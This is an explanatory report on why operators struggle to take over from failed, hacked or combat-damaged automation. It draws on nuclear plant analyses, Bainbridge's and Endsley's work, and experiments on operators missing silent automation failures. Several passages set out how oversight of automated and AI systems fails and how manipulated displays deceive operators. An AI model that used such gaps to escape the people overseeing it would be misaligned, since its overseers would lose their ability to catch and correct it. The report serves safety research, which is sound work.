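# Designing automation for failure, hacking and combat damage: why operators cannot be expected to keep broad situational awareness

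## What operators are asked to do when automation degrades

Power stations, airliners, warships and air-defence batteries rely on automation for much of their routine work, and most of them keep someone at a console to watch it and take over if it fails. Researchers have studied this standby role for about half a century, mostly for ordinary breakdowns. The same operator is also expected to take over when an intruder has tampered with the system or an enemy has hit it.

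A nuclear power station is one example of what the job involves. In a pressurised-water reactor, hot water from the reactor boils a separate supply of water in a vessel called the steam generator, and the steam drives a turbine. If the water level there strays too far outside its limits, the reactor trips, or shuts down automatically. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Managing the Effects of Degraded Digital Instrumentation and Control Conditions*, published in December 2025, describes how one operating plant holds the level steady. Two identical computers, a main and a backup, calculate how far a feedwater valve should open. Small panels in the control room show the actual and target levels and have buttons for switching between automatic and manual control. Each computer also has its own screen, which goes blank after about ten minutes without use.

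Suppose the plant is at full power, the valve is on automatic, and the signal carrying the main computer's command drops to zero. At first, the valve controller passes the zero along. A neighbouring controller then detects the bad signal and becomes a manual control for the valve. It displays a short failure message, and after a delay another message appears elsewhere. No sound alerts the operator, who must now control the level manually because automatic control has ended.

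The operator has to notice the fault, work out what has failed, decide what to do and take over in time. The fault appears on a small panel, with no sound to alert the operator. The cause could be a failed command signal, a stuck valve, a leak or a bad gauge, and the displays sometimes show only that something has failed, so operators need maintenance staff to find out what. The decision is also easy to get wrong, because the five faults in this controller that end automatic control require different responses. For three of them, the operator must control the valve from the neighbouring controller, and for the other two, from the valve's own panel. Meanwhile, the level may be drifting towards a trip.

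Analysts working for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission traced 22 such faults from the component to the control-room displays. Five of them end automatic control and leave the operator with an urgent task, but none of the five sets off an alarm when it occurs. The other 17 leave the automation running with less in reserve, and eight of those give the control room no sign. One fault affects only a display. The level reading falls to zero while the automation, which does not use that reading, continues to work correctly. An operator who believed the reading and added water could cause the trip they are supposed to prevent. The analysts thought this unlikely because other instruments would contradict the false reading. They studied one controller on paper, so their work shows what operators would see but not how quickly they would respond.

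### Situational awareness, broad and narrow

At that moment the operator needs situational awareness, also called situation awareness. The usual definition, which comes from the engineer Mica Endsley, has three levels. They are perceiving what matters in a situation, comprehending what it means, and projecting what will happen next. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a National Academies study for the US Air Force, adopts this definition. In the feedwater case, the operator perceives that the level is falling, comprehends that the valve has lost its command signal, and projects that the reactor will trip unless someone opens the valve by hand.

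A person can have the first level without the second. For example, a tank might have one sensor for the water level and one for the outflow, with a display that calculates the inflow from the two. If the level sensor drifts upwards, the display shows a rising level and a rising inflow, which are consistent with each other but wrong. A sensor on the inflow pipe would expose the fault, because it would show as much water entering as leaving while the level appeared to rise. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses this example to explain why operators have trouble telling a failed sensor from a failed process. It is also a simple case of a silent failure, one that produces no alarm and leaves the output looking normal.

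Many operator errors seem to come from misunderstanding the situation. In simulator experiments from 1991 that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission cites, 70 percent of the crews' errors were in assessing the situation. An operator who understands the plant but presses the wrong button has a good chance of catching the slip, because the plant does not respond as expected. But an operator who misunderstands the plant can take a series of harmful actions, each consistent with that misunderstanding.

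Under the National Academies' definition of team awareness, each member should have the awareness that their own responsibilities require, and analysts have established methods for listing those requirements. Someone whose only task is to keep the water in one steam generator at its target level needs narrow awareness, limited to a few facts such as the level, the flows in and out, the valve position and whether automatic control is on. A designer can put all of them on one panel. Someone on standby for any fault needs broad situational awareness, a continuously current understanding of the whole system and its surroundings, because nobody can list in advance the facts that will matter when any part could fail in any way.

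### Supervisory control and "the loop"

A machine normally moves the feedwater valve, while the operator sets goals, monitors and intervenes. Engineers call this arrangement supervisory control. Wickens, Hollands and colleagues (2015), in *Engineering Psychology and Human Performance*, trace the idea to Sheridan and Verplank, who in 1978 also proposed a ten-level scale from fully manual to fully automatic operation. The degree of automation here means how much of the sensing, analysis, deciding and acting the machine does.

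As automation increases, operators do less and monitor more, and people who mostly monitor respond worse when they must suddenly act. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. According to the National Academies, these operators are slow to detect a problem and then slow to understand it. The National Academies add that manual skills fade with disuse, and they expect this loss to do the most harm when a cyberattack has compromised the computers and operators need those skills.

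Officials and companies also use the word "loop" in phrases meant to reassure the public. In common usage, according to DiNapoli's *The End of the Loop* (2026), a human "in the loop" takes a direct part in the process, a human "on the loop" oversees a process that is otherwise automated, and a human "off" or "out of" the loop is absent. Human Rights Watch applied the terms to weapons in its 2012 report *Losing Humanity*. An in-the-loop weapon attacks only on a human command, while an on-the-loop weapon selects targets and attacks by itself, though an operator can override it.

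An operator who can override a machine may still be unable to do so in time. Human Rights Watch counted some on-the-loop weapons as fully autonomous because the supervision was so limited. According to the National Academies, a person on the loop is not expected to step in before the automation makes an error, but may be able to switch it off or change its behaviour afterwards. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that governs American weapons of this kind, defines an operator-supervised autonomous weapon as one designed to let operators intervene and end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs, even after a weapon failure. The two accounts are compatible only if a person has enough time between the error and the damage to notice, understand and act, and neither "on the loop" nor "operator-supervised" indicates how much time there will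 be.

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) take this complaint furthest in *Humanwashing*. They use the word, modelled on "greenwashing", to mean mentioning a human to make a system look safe without disclosing what that human can actually do. They trace part of the confusion to the difference between information loops and control loops, since a person can be in an information loop without being in the control loop. In an information loop, a person is kept informed, as when a colleague copies them into an email, and usually need not act. In a control loop, sensors send readings to a controller, which sends instructions back to the equipment.

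Wilson and colleagues mainly target software that assists or makes decisions, in fields such as healthcare and finance, where they argue that no real control loop exists. A reactor operator does work within a control loop, so only part of the criticism applies. They would replace the slogan with questions that also apply to the reactor operator: who is involved, what they can see, when they can intervene, and whether intervening has any effect.

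*DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written by the Washington think tank CSIS before the 2023 revision, pointed out that the US policy neither required a "human in the loop" nor contained the words. The Department of Defense instead asks for designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This wording leaves open how much the person exercising the judgment must know.

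### Failure, hacking and combat damage

Engineers say a system is in a degraded mode when it runs with some of its sensors, links, software, equipment or crew lost or unreliable, whether because a part wore out or a missile hit. The Department of Defense defines "failure" to include malfunctions, coding errors, human error, cyberattack, jamming, spoofing and other enemy action, as well as losses of function that are only perceived. This broad definition suits a policy meant to prevent unintended attacks whatever their cause. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's study uses a much narrower definition that excludes sabotage and cyberattack. Neither definition shows how the causes differ for the operator.

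A random failure usually affects one part, at a time nobody chose. It may be silent, as eight of the feedwater faults are, but nobody is trying to hide it, and it often leaves a contradiction that an alert operator can find. Cross-checking is therefore a good strategy. If one gauge disagrees with three others, that gauge is probably broken. Cross-checking stops working in a common-cause failure, when one event disables several supposedly independent parts at once. The two feedwater computers run identical software, so a single programming error could make both the main computer and the backup fail together.

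An intruder can choose to attack during a night shift or an emergency. According to *Human-Machine Weapons Engagement Decisions* (Johnson, Miller and colleagues, 2021), an attacker might take control of a computer that advises a crew on when to fire, corrupt its output, jam it, shut it down, or gain access to the information behind its decisions. Only jamming and shutdown are likely to be obvious to the crew right away. The National Academies similarly distinguish obvious attacks, which deny service or knock out trusted sensors, from subtle ones, which alter the data. Cross-checking can make things worse in a subtle attack. If the intruder controls the network that carries the readings from four gauges, their agreement is weak evidence, but it may still reassure the operator.

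Combat damage is a common-cause failure that also affects the crew. A hit on a warship can cut power, data cables and cooling in the same compartment, including lines that looked independent on the designer's diagram because they served different systems. It may disable identification friend or foe (IFF), the radio question-and-answer system military units use to recognise their own side, while the crew still has to decide whom to shoot at. The crew usually knows that something is wrong, but the extent of the damage is hard to judge. Dozens of alarms may sound at once, some of them from broken sensors, and the crew may be hurt, fighting a fire and expecting a second hit.

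These causes can also occur together, since an enemy may jam, hack and shoot in the same hour. The operator does not know at first which one is responsible. The same falling gauge could mean a worn sensor, false data from an intruder or a severed pipe. Switching to the backup display is a sensible response to a worn sensor, but it achieves nothing if the intruder controls that display too, and it wastes time if water is pouring out of the pipe.

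### Losing the view, losing the controls

*Loss of View* (2020), an entry in the public catalogue of attack techniques kept by the American research organisation MITRE, covers cases in which operators can no longer see the state of a system and someone has to go to the equipment and work on it by hand. The process may still be running well. In Poland in 2025, for instance, attackers damaged control devices and operator workstations, and power-distribution operators could no longer monitor their facility.

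A manipulated view is harder to deal with because the attacker shows the operator a false state. MITRE's *Manipulation of View* (2020) warns that the process may be in a very different condition from the one displayed, and that operators may then issue commands that cause serious failures. The Stuxnet malware manipulated the view by replaying earlier process readings to operators. An operator who sees false readings can follow every procedure correctly and still cause the damage the attacker intended.

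Loss of control means that the operator's commands no longer take effect. MITRE's *Loss of Control* (2020) stresses that this can outlast the interference that caused it. In 2026 attackers changed the passwords on controllers at American water utilities, which locked operators out of their water towers and pumping equipment. MITRE calls shorter interruptions, which end when the interference does, denial of view and denial of control.

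The catalogue covers only attackers, but a burnt-out display or a shell splinter can also cause loss of view or loss of control. In terms of the two loops, loss of view cuts the path that brings information to the operator, and loss of control cuts the path that carries instructions back. When the view is manipulated, both paths seem intact, so the operator has no obvious reason to distrust them.

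### Two ways to respond

Can people do this job when the system has failed, been hacked or taken combat damage? If not, what should designers do?

One answer is to improve the operator's awareness, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission mostly takes this approach. Its analysts recommend an alarm to show whether the feedwater valve is on automatic or manual, indications for the hidden faults, and training in how displays fail, when to override a degraded system and how to switch to a backup. These are modest, sensible fixes for foreseen faults. They help less with unforeseen faults, and little against an intruder who can falsify the new indications along with the old ones.

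The other answer is to design the system so that its safety does not depend on the operator's awareness. One method is graceful degradation, in which the system loses functions in planned steps, starting with the least important, instead of all at once. Another is a fallback state, a condition of acceptable risk that the system can reach without prompt human help. The Department of Defense takes a similar approach when it requires that a weapon unable to complete an engagement within the intended time and area either end the engagement or get further input from the operator before continuing. Only the second option depends on the operator's awareness. The "safe fail" strategy of Johnson and colleagues also relies partly on the operator, since it includes both self-diagnosis by the machine and manual override by a person.

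The system also needs a fallback state that is safe enough. Tripping a reactor is a well-established one, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission notes that a trip is itself a disturbance that tests the operators and may test the safety systems. An aircraft cannot simply stop in flight, and a warship under attack is not safe if it shuts down its defences. Designers of such systems may not be able to do without the operator altogether, but they can still choose whether to ask the operator for a broad understanding of everything or for a narrow decision that someone under pressure could plausibly make.

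## Theory: why people who oversee reliable automation lose awareness

The case against depending on an operator's broad understanding developed after the 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which weakened public confidence in complex technology. Investigators found operator errors among the causes. Strauch (2017), in *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years*, recounts how managers, designers and regulators then called for removing human operators from such systems. Several researchers answered that this would make things worse, and the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why in a short paper.

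### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation*, a study of the process industries with some examples from aircraft, Bainbridge (1983) defines an irony as a combination of circumstances that produces the opposite of what one would expect. The designer regards the operator as unreliable and so automates the work. But designers also make errors, which can become a major source of operating trouble, and they can automate only what they know how to automate. The operator has to do everything else, which may be an "arbitrary collection of tasks" with little support for doing them.

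Most of what remains is watching that the automation works, and taking over (or fetching someone more experienced) when it does not.

It is hard to keep watching something that rarely changes. Norman Mackworth began the systematic study of vigilance in the 1940s with experiments in which people watched a pointer for an occasional double jump. Bainbridge concluded from this research that even a highly motivated person cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Strauch says more mildly that the quality of monitoring deteriorates after about 30 minutes. The milder claim seems safer, since someone who misses more signals than before still catches some. The decline is still a practical problem, because a shift lasts for hours and a fault may come at any time. Managers sometimes make operators keep a log to hold their attention,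 but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Bainbridge therefore assigns monitoring to an automatic alarm with a sound signal, then asks who will notice when the alarm stops working. The operator probably won't, because people do not monitor equipment effectively once it has run acceptably for a long time. Where someone must notice a rare event quickly, she accepts that "alarms on alarms" may be necessary. Each extra alarm also needs something to check it. A designer can make each added layer simpler than the one beneath it, which helps against wear and programming errors but not against an intruder.

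The operator also has to judge whether the automation is making good decisions. A computer that follows fully specified rules works faster than a person and takes more factors into account, so nobody can check in real time that it is following the rules. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable. If the company installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough for the job, human judgement is also a poor way to catch the computer's mistakes.

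Operators who take over from automation need control skills they have not been using, because the automation has been doing the work. Experienced operators can move a process to a new level smoothly with few adjustments, while inexperienced operators overshoot, correct and overshoot again. The ability to judge how much to adjust and when fades with disuse, so a veteran who has spent years monitoring may handle the controls like a beginner. Such an operator also has trouble interpreting how the plant responds, because a swing in the level after a correction looks the same whether the plant is faulty or the correction was clumsy.

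Knowledge of the process fades as well. People retrieve best what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. They don't retain classroom teaching without practice. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of 1983 relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have.

Operators also need a shorter-lived kind of knowledge, which is closest to what is now called broad situational awareness. An operator in control keeps a running picture of the process, made up of predictions and decisions already worked out. This picture takes time to build, so manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who must take over from automation in seconds doesn't have that time and acts on minimal information.

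The automation can also hide a fault. Suppose a pipe carrying feedwater to a steam generator starts to leak. When the water level in the generator falls, the controller opens the feedwater valve a little further to restore it. As the leak grows, the valve keeps opening, and the level reading stays normal until the valve can open no further. Then the level drops quickly. Someone working the valve by hand would probably have noticed that it was taking more and more water to hold the level. Bainbridge calls this "camouflage" and recommends that the automation monitor its own variables for unusual movement and report it.

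For the same reason, she opposed graceful degradation in computers and wrote that "automatic systems should fail obviously". She used "graceful degradation" to mean performance that fades gradually, as a tired person's does. Her advice is compatible with a system that drops functions in planned steps and announces each one.

Bainbridge argued that what should replace the operator's awareness depends on how quickly a failure develops. If shutting down is simple and cheap, the system should do it automatically. If the process can be left for several minutes, a person can work out what is happening and act. When there is somewhat less time, heavily practised responses can help the operator gain time, provided that the designers understand the possible failures well enough to cover every category. If a failure develops within a few seconds, the response must be automatic and reliable. If such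 a response cannot be built and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, the process should not be built. She also noted that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may need the most spending on operator training. Simulators help with known faults but cannot reproduce unknown ones.

The paper bases its argument on other people's studies and on observation, and reports no experiment of its own. Some of its evidence is anecdotal, such as the automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift to stop operators from switching the process to manual. Later retellings tend to omit its concession that manual operators, who notice abnormal behaviour in the variables they use for control, may be as poor as anyone at noticing changes in the rest. Returning work to operators would therefore restore their awareness of that work, but not necessarily give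 them awareness of the whole system, which they may never have had.

### The automation conundrum

In *From Here to Autonomy* (2017), Mica Endsley, who defined the three levels of situational awareness, condensed about 30 years of research into what she called the automation conundrum. The conundrum is that as designers add automation and make it more reliable and robust, the people overseeing it become less likely to be aware of critical information and less likely to be able to take over. Endsley (2023) explains in *Ironies of artificial intelligence* that "more automation" can mean more functions, longer periods of use, higher levels of automation or longer sequences of tasks.

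Endsley (2018), in *A Model of Human Autonomy Interaction*, lists three causes of this loss of awareness. The first is poor feedback, since automating a task changes the information that reaches the operator, sometimes by accident and sometimes by design. Charles Billings, in a commentary in Garland and Endsley's *Experimental Analysis and Measurement of Situation Awareness* (1995), says that designers leave information out because they did not think the user would need it, or withhold it to keep the operator from "mucking about" with the system. The second cause is vigilance and trust, because people look less often at something that has always worked. The third is passive processing, in which people take in less when they watch decisions being made than when they make them. Bainbridge had suspected a similar problem with displays. People remember information better when they have had to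 work out its meaning, so a display that requires no thought may teach the operator very little about the plant.

Designers can fix some of these causes more easily than others. Better displays can correct poor feedback. Passivity and lapses of vigilance are harder to cure because they come from having little to do, and operators have less to do as the automation improves.

More reliable automation can be safer overall even if it makes operators worse at catching failures. In an invented example, one system fails once in 1,000 hours and its operator misses one failure in ten, which gives an accident every 10,000 hours. An improved version fails once in 10,000 hours. Its operator, now out of practice, misses half of the failures, but accidents still become half as frequent, at one every 20,000 hours. Christopher Wickens's term "lumberjack effect" refers to the same tradeoff, in which automation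 improves routine performance but worsens outcomes when something unusual happens.

The calculation changes if an enemy causes the failure, because a low rate of random breakdown does not protect against deliberate attack. Once the failure has occurred, what matters is the operator's chance of missing it, which in the example has risen from 10 percent to 50 percent. Reliability in peacetime is therefore a poor guide to how a crew will cope with a hacked or damaged system, and by Endsley's reasoning a long record of reliability makes the crew less ready.

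Endsley has since extended the argument to AI. *Ironies of artificial intelligence* argues that the old problems carry over unchanged, because they come from how automation changes the person's role and not from how engineers build it. It also adds five new ironies. One of them, that AI is "still not that intelligent", described the systems of 2023 and is now out of date. The other four do not depend on it, since each describes something that gets worse for the overseer as AI gets better.

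- Systems that learn from data have no visible rules to study, and some change after training, so the operator's picture of how they behave goes out of date.
- People normally compensate for a weak system by paying more attention when it is likely to struggle. To do that they must know when their awareness is low, and a meta-analysis of 37 studies found very little correlation between how aware people thought they were and how aware they were.
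- Hidden biases are hard for users to correct, partly because people start from the AI's recommendation and then look for evidence that agrees with it. Their check is not an independent one.
- Fluent, confident language removes the cues that people use to judge information, such as its source, its age and any conflicting data.

Independence matters most for an operator on standby, whose value as a safeguard depends on being able to disagree with the machine. Endsley thinks the operator's awareness can be improved, and the 2023 paper cites two meta-analyses in which displays of what an AI system was doing improved awareness and reduced the out-of-the-loop problem. Endsley is less optimistic about explanations of the AI's reasoning, because people making decisions in real time may not have time to read them.

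### A worked example: 20 subsystems and one operator

Some simple arithmetic shows how little of the problem comes from carelessness. The figures are illustrative and describe no real control room.

An operator checks 20 subsystems in turn and spends 6 seconds on each, so a full scan takes 120 seconds. A fault in one subsystem must be dealt with within 30 seconds, and diagnosing it takes 20, so the operator has to look at that subsystem within 10 seconds of the fault. If the fault is equally likely to begin at any point in the scan, the chance of doing so is 10/120, or about 8 percent.

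In general, the chance is the time allowed minus the diagnosis time, all divided by the length of a full scan, up to 100 percent. Changing one figure at a time gives an idea of which ones matter.

| Change to the example | Chance of looking in time |
|---|---|
| None | 8% |
| 3 seconds per subsystem instead of 6 | 17% |
| 10 subsystems instead of 20 | 17% |
| Diagnosis in 10 seconds instead of 20 | 17% |
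| 60 seconds allowed instead of 30 | 33% |

Looking twice as fast would only double the small share of faults that the operator catches. Slowing the failure to allow twice as much time would help more, at least in this example, because diagnosis uses up most of the original 30 seconds and almost all of the extra time goes to the search. With 140 seconds, the operator would catch every fault.

Skilled operators look more often at whatever seems likely to fail. If this operator spends half the time on two critical subsystems, still at 6 seconds a look, each of those gets a look every 24 seconds, and the chance of catching a fault there rises to 42 percent. Each of the other 18 gets a look every 216 seconds, and the chance there falls to under 5 percent. If all 20 are equally likely to fail, the overall chance of catching a fault is still 8 percent. Uneven scanning helps only when the operator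 knows where trouble will come from, and an attacker has good reason to choose one of the 18 subsystems that get less attention.

These figures assume that a glance reveals the fault. If the failure is silent, or an intruder fakes a normal reading, the operator has no chance of spotting it, however fast they scan. The figures also assume that the operator never tires, never stops to do anything else and diagnoses correctly every time. But they leave out cues that might draw attention to the fault early, such as an odd vibration, a colleague's remark or a second gauge moving with the first.

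If an alarm identifies the right subsystem, the operator doesn't have to search for it. The operator can start at once, needs 20 seconds and has 10 seconds to spare. Bainbridge likewise argued that in a plant with many control loops, nobody could get to the correct part quickly without alarms.

Combat damage can overload an operator even when every alarm works perfectly. Suppose a hit raises five faults at once and each takes 60 seconds to handle. An operator who handles them one at a time does not begin the fifth until 240 seconds have passed. A second operator would cut that wait to 120 seconds, if the faults are separate enough for two people to work on at once. The 60-second figure is optimistic if the faults interact or if the crew must first decide which is most urgent. Better alarms do not shorten this work. Bainbridge warned that a proliferation of flashing red lights would confuse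 the operator, and designers now limit alarm rates for that reason.

### Does "loss of situational awareness" explain anything?

Some researchers object to treating awareness as something a person can have or lose, with consequences for what happens next, as the discussion so far has done. Flach (1995), in *Situation Awareness: Proceed with Caution*, accepts the term as a description of a phenomenon but objects to using it as a cause. If investigators infer from a crash that the pilot lost awareness, and then explain the crash by the loss of awareness, their reasoning is circular. Flach called the concept, used in this way, a simple and easily understood wrong answer that would hold research back.

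Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, broadened this criticism, using as their main example complacency, the idea that reliable automation makes people careless. They argued that such ideas replace one label with another instead of breaking the first into parts one can measure, that no evidence could prove them false, and that people apply them to situations they were never meant to cover. They proposed studying what people do and putting less weight on inferred states of mind.

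The dispute has practical consequences. According to Dekker's *The danger of losing situation awareness* (2015), 85 percent of the reports that Australia's transport safety investigators issued in 1996 referred to a loss of situation awareness. A cause cited that often does little to distinguish one accident from another. Prosecutors have also used the phrase in a criminal case against an operator after an accident that killed two people. Dekker objects that the "loss" is only the gap between what the operator knew then and what the investigator knows now, a gap anyone can find in hindsight.

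Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008 that awareness is measurable, that it is distinct from performance and that claims about it can be proved false. In *Situation Awareness Misconceptions and Misunderstandings* (2015), Endsley separately argued that the critics had misunderstood the model. In the best-known measure, researchers stop a simulation without warning, ask the operator about the situation and compare the answers with the facts. They can find out what the operator knew without waiting for a crash, which avoids circular reasoning.

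Awareness can also depend on workload. *Situational Awareness in the Commercial Aircraft Cockpit*, by Adams and Pew, argued that staying aware takes mental effort and should be counted as part of a crew's workload. In *Divergence in situation awareness and workload*, Endsley, Dixon and colleagues (2024) measured the awareness of people operating unmanned vehicles on an inspection task and found that it fell by about 20 percent as workload rose. A damaged ship or aircraft creates a great deal of work, so the crew's awareness is likely to fall just when they need it most. Researchers cannot stop the action on a real ship or aircraft to question the crew, so Festa, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Physiological measurement of situation awareness*, tested whether brain recordings could replace the questions.

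Bakdash and colleagues (2021), most of them psychologists at the US Army Research Laboratory, combined 678 results from 77 papers to test whether measured awareness predicts how well people perform. They found an average correlation of 0.26, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, which corresponds to about 7 percent of the variation in performance. Individual results could plausibly lie anywhere between −0.15 and 0.60. A later meta-analysis of 87 studies, *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), reports a moderate association.

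If awareness were merely another name for performing well, its correlation with performance should be close to 1, so the concept is not purely circular. But a correlation of 0.26 is weak support for treating awareness as the main cause of good performance. Imperfect measurement and the inclusion of tasks that require little awareness probably lower the figure. Even so, Bakdash and colleagues warn that improving awareness may not improve performance by a meaningful amount. Designers should therefore test directly whether operators can take over, rather than accept a high awareness score as proof.

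Bainbridge's case survives this criticism because she made it without the term. Unpractised skills fade, automatic controllers hide leaks by compensating for them, and 20 subsystems take two minutes to scan. An experimenter can check each of these directly, without relying on claims about states of mind, and people do detect failures better when they have been controlling a system than when they have been monitoring it. The criticism most weakens the trust part of Endsley's second cause, where it is easy to infer complacency from a missed fault and then use complacency to explain why the fault was missed.

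Billings, in Garland and Endsley's volume, suggests a way to use the concept of situational awareness without blaming the operator. He borrows a distinction between ideal awareness, which would match the real situation perfectly; attainable awareness, the best a perfect observer could do with the information available; and actual awareness. If expert operators consistently fall short of the attainable level, the displays or the training are at fault. If the attainable level falls too far short of the ideal, the system has usually failed to supply information the operator needs. Hacking and combat damage mostly cause this second problem, because they reduce what anyone at the console could know, however diligent.

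### People as a source of recovery

Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, object to treating the operator as a weak component, as the theory so far does. They call the variability of human performance an "indispensable asset", whereas engineers tend to treat it as a defect and try to remove it through training, procedures, design and automation. Work as designers imagine it always differs from work as people do it, and people keep systems running by adjusting to the difference.

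In one of their examples, anaesthetic teams received a new system for monitoring patients during heart bypass operations. In its standard form, the system did not let them follow rapid changes in blood pressure. So before each operation, the technicians plugged in the cables, labelled and zeroed each channel, and rearranged the display until the team could follow those changes. They came to call the result the "normal" screen. The monitoring depended on this preparation, which the designers had not planned.

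Improvisation can also go wrong. Dekker (2003), in *Failure to adapt or adaptations that fail*, describes a double bind in which operators may stick to a procedure when the situation calls for departing from it, or depart from it and make things worse. It is often clear only afterwards which mistake they made. Hollnagel and Dekker say that no system would function without human variability, but they support this with cases rather than a count of how often improvisation succeeds. Such a count would be hard to make because a successful rescue may leave no accident report.

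Bainbridge also wrote that people can be "impressive problem solvers" when they have time, but that they are less effective under time pressure. The technicians in the operating theatre had time, and at every operation they handled the equipment themselves before the patient depended on it. An operator who has been monitoring for hours and hears an alarm with 30 seconds to act has none of those advantages. Designers can reasonably rely on human ingenuity for a repair that takes an hour without also relying on it for the first 30 seconds.

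## Experiments in which the automation fails

Researchers make automation fail on purpose to test whether operators notice the failure and recover from it. In a typical experiment, people run a simulated system with a computer's help until the computer misses a fault, gives a wrong answer or stops. The researchers then compare them with people who had less help or none. The planned faults in the experiments below simulate ordinary breakdowns and errors, and none of the experiments includes an attacker.

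### Missed failures under steady automation

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports the classic test. Forty people used a simple flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They kept a target centred and managed fuel by hand while the computer monitored the system for malfunctions. For some participants, the computer's detection rate stayed constant, either high or low. For the others, it switched between high and low every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, the participants with a constant rate were detecting substantially fewer of the malfunctions that the computer missed.

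A year earlier, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) described a version with 24 adults in more detail in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*. Each of four meters had a pointer that wandered around the middle of its scale. Sixteen times in every ten-minute block, one of the pointers shifted away from the middle. Normally a red light came on and the computer corrected the fault within four seconds. When the automation failed, it did so silently. A green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had to spot the fault from the pointer alone and press a key. If they did not, the fault disappeared ten seconds after it began.

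The more reliable computer caught 14 of the 16 malfunctions and the less reliable one caught nine, leaving the participant to catch the rest. Participants whose computer alternated between the two levels of reliability were soon catching more than 80 percent of the malfunctions it missed, while the detection rate of those whose computer had constant reliability stayed low. When the researchers switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes, the participants who had worked with constant reliability improved but never caught up with the others.

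The paper's explanation was complacency, but some of the details do not fit. Participants whose computer always missed seven malfunctions did no better than those whose computer always missed two. Within this range, performance depended on whether the computer's reliability changed, not on how high it was. This result does not fit the automation conundrum well, although both computers were far less reliable than most industrial equipment.

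The participants also had other work. When monitoring was their only task, people in the 1993 experiments detected failures very efficiently, whatever the pattern of reliability. In the 1992 version, the researchers told participants to concentrate on the two manual tasks, but warned them that the automation was not completely reliable. Someone who looked mainly at the joystick task was partly following instructions, so "complacency" may be the wrong word, as Dekker and Hollnagel would argue. The result still matters for design, because people missed silent failures when they had other work to do, and operators in an emergency nearly always have other work.

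### Taking over after the failure

An operator who notices a failure must then take over the work. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested how well people do this in 1995, using a navigation task. Participants made decisions with help from an expert system, a program that gives advice based on stored rules, and had varying amounts of control. Then the expert system failed. People who had lost awareness while using it took longer to decide on their own, and those who had kept more control lost less awareness. Endsley and Kiris thought passive processing of information was the most likely cause of the lost awareness.

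In *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997), Endsley and the engineer David Kaber then divided the operator's job more finely, into four functions: monitoring the system, generating options, selecting one, and implementing it. They gave each function to the person, the computer or both, which produced ten levels from manual control to full automation.

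Thirty students used a simulation in which boxes of various colours and sizes moved towards the centre of a screen. They earned rewards for eliminating boxes and received penalties for any that reached the centre, and there were always too many boxes to eliminate. Each student completed four ten-minute trials. In two of these, the automation failed three times at random moments, and the student had to work by hand for one minute. In the other two, the researchers froze the screen three times and asked questions to measure awareness.

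In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, Endsley and Kaber (1999) found that handing over implementation to the computer helped only while the automation worked. Students dealt with the most boxes when they chose the strategy themselves and the computer helped carry it out. They dealt with fewer when they devised the strategy together with the computer, and let the most through under manual control. When the automation failed, people who had stopped carrying out the actions themselves recovered less well.

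Short periods of automation may do no harm. In another experiment in the 1992 report, Parasuraman and colleagues had 24 young adults do three flight tasks by hand for ten minutes, let the computer do one of them for the next ten, and then take it back. The participants repeated the cycle four times, and the researchers found no lasting harm to performance when people resumed manual control. With only six people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect.

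*What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction* (Wickens, 2021), presented to a NASA audience, describes a robot-arm experiment that gave people longer to get used to the automation. The task was to move a simulated arm to a target without hitting anything, using three camera views that are hard to combine. One group steered by hand, a second steered by hand with an orange line on the screen showing the correct path, and a third watched an autopilot follow the line. Everyone had several hours of practice with automation that worked perfectly, followed by six normal trials. In the seventh, the coordinates were wrong and the line led into a table. The warning that should have sounded near a hazard also failed.

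The researchers counted collisions with the table and entries into a forbidden zone. Performance with the autopilot was the best in the normal trials but the worst in the seventh. The orange line also improved normal performance, and worsened it only slightly when the line was wrong. People following the line still moved the arm themselves, which probably gave them more reason to watch where it was going.

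A second project in the same talk tested whether a better display could reduce the drop in performance when automation fails. 48 people with experience of air traffic control used an aid that recommended how to keep aircraft apart. The aid gave good advice for several blocks of work, then recommended a manoeuvre that would have sent an aircraft into the path of another. Controllers resolved fewer conflicts on this first failure than when the aid was right. Half of them had an extra display that showed the aircraft and their altitudes from the side, which an ordinary radar screen does not. Their performance dropped much less on the first failure, and they answered more questions about the airspace correctly.

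Human-factors researchers call this kind of help transparency, which means showing what the automation is doing and why, or showing the raw data it uses. Wickens's *Black Swans, Complacency and Automation Bias* summarises 15 studies of transparency. Twelve found that it made automation failures less harmful, and none found that it made them more harmful. But transparency helps only if operators have correct information to check the automation against. In the air-traffic experiment only the advice was wrong, so controllers could check it against correct altitudes. A side view built from faulty altitude readings would have supported the bad advice.

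### Pooling 18 experiments

Experiments differ in their tasks, their participants and how the automation fails, so a pattern in one may not appear in another. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) therefore combines 18 experiments that varied the degree of automation.

The team rated the degree of automation higher when the computer took on a later stage of the work, from sensing to acting, or did more within a stage. Wickens illustrates this with a system that helps pilots avoid collisions. At the low end, it displays all nearby aircraft. At a higher degree, it shows only the most threatening one. Higher still, it suggests that the pilot climb or turn left, and at the high end it tells the pilot to climb, or takes control and makes the aircraft climb.

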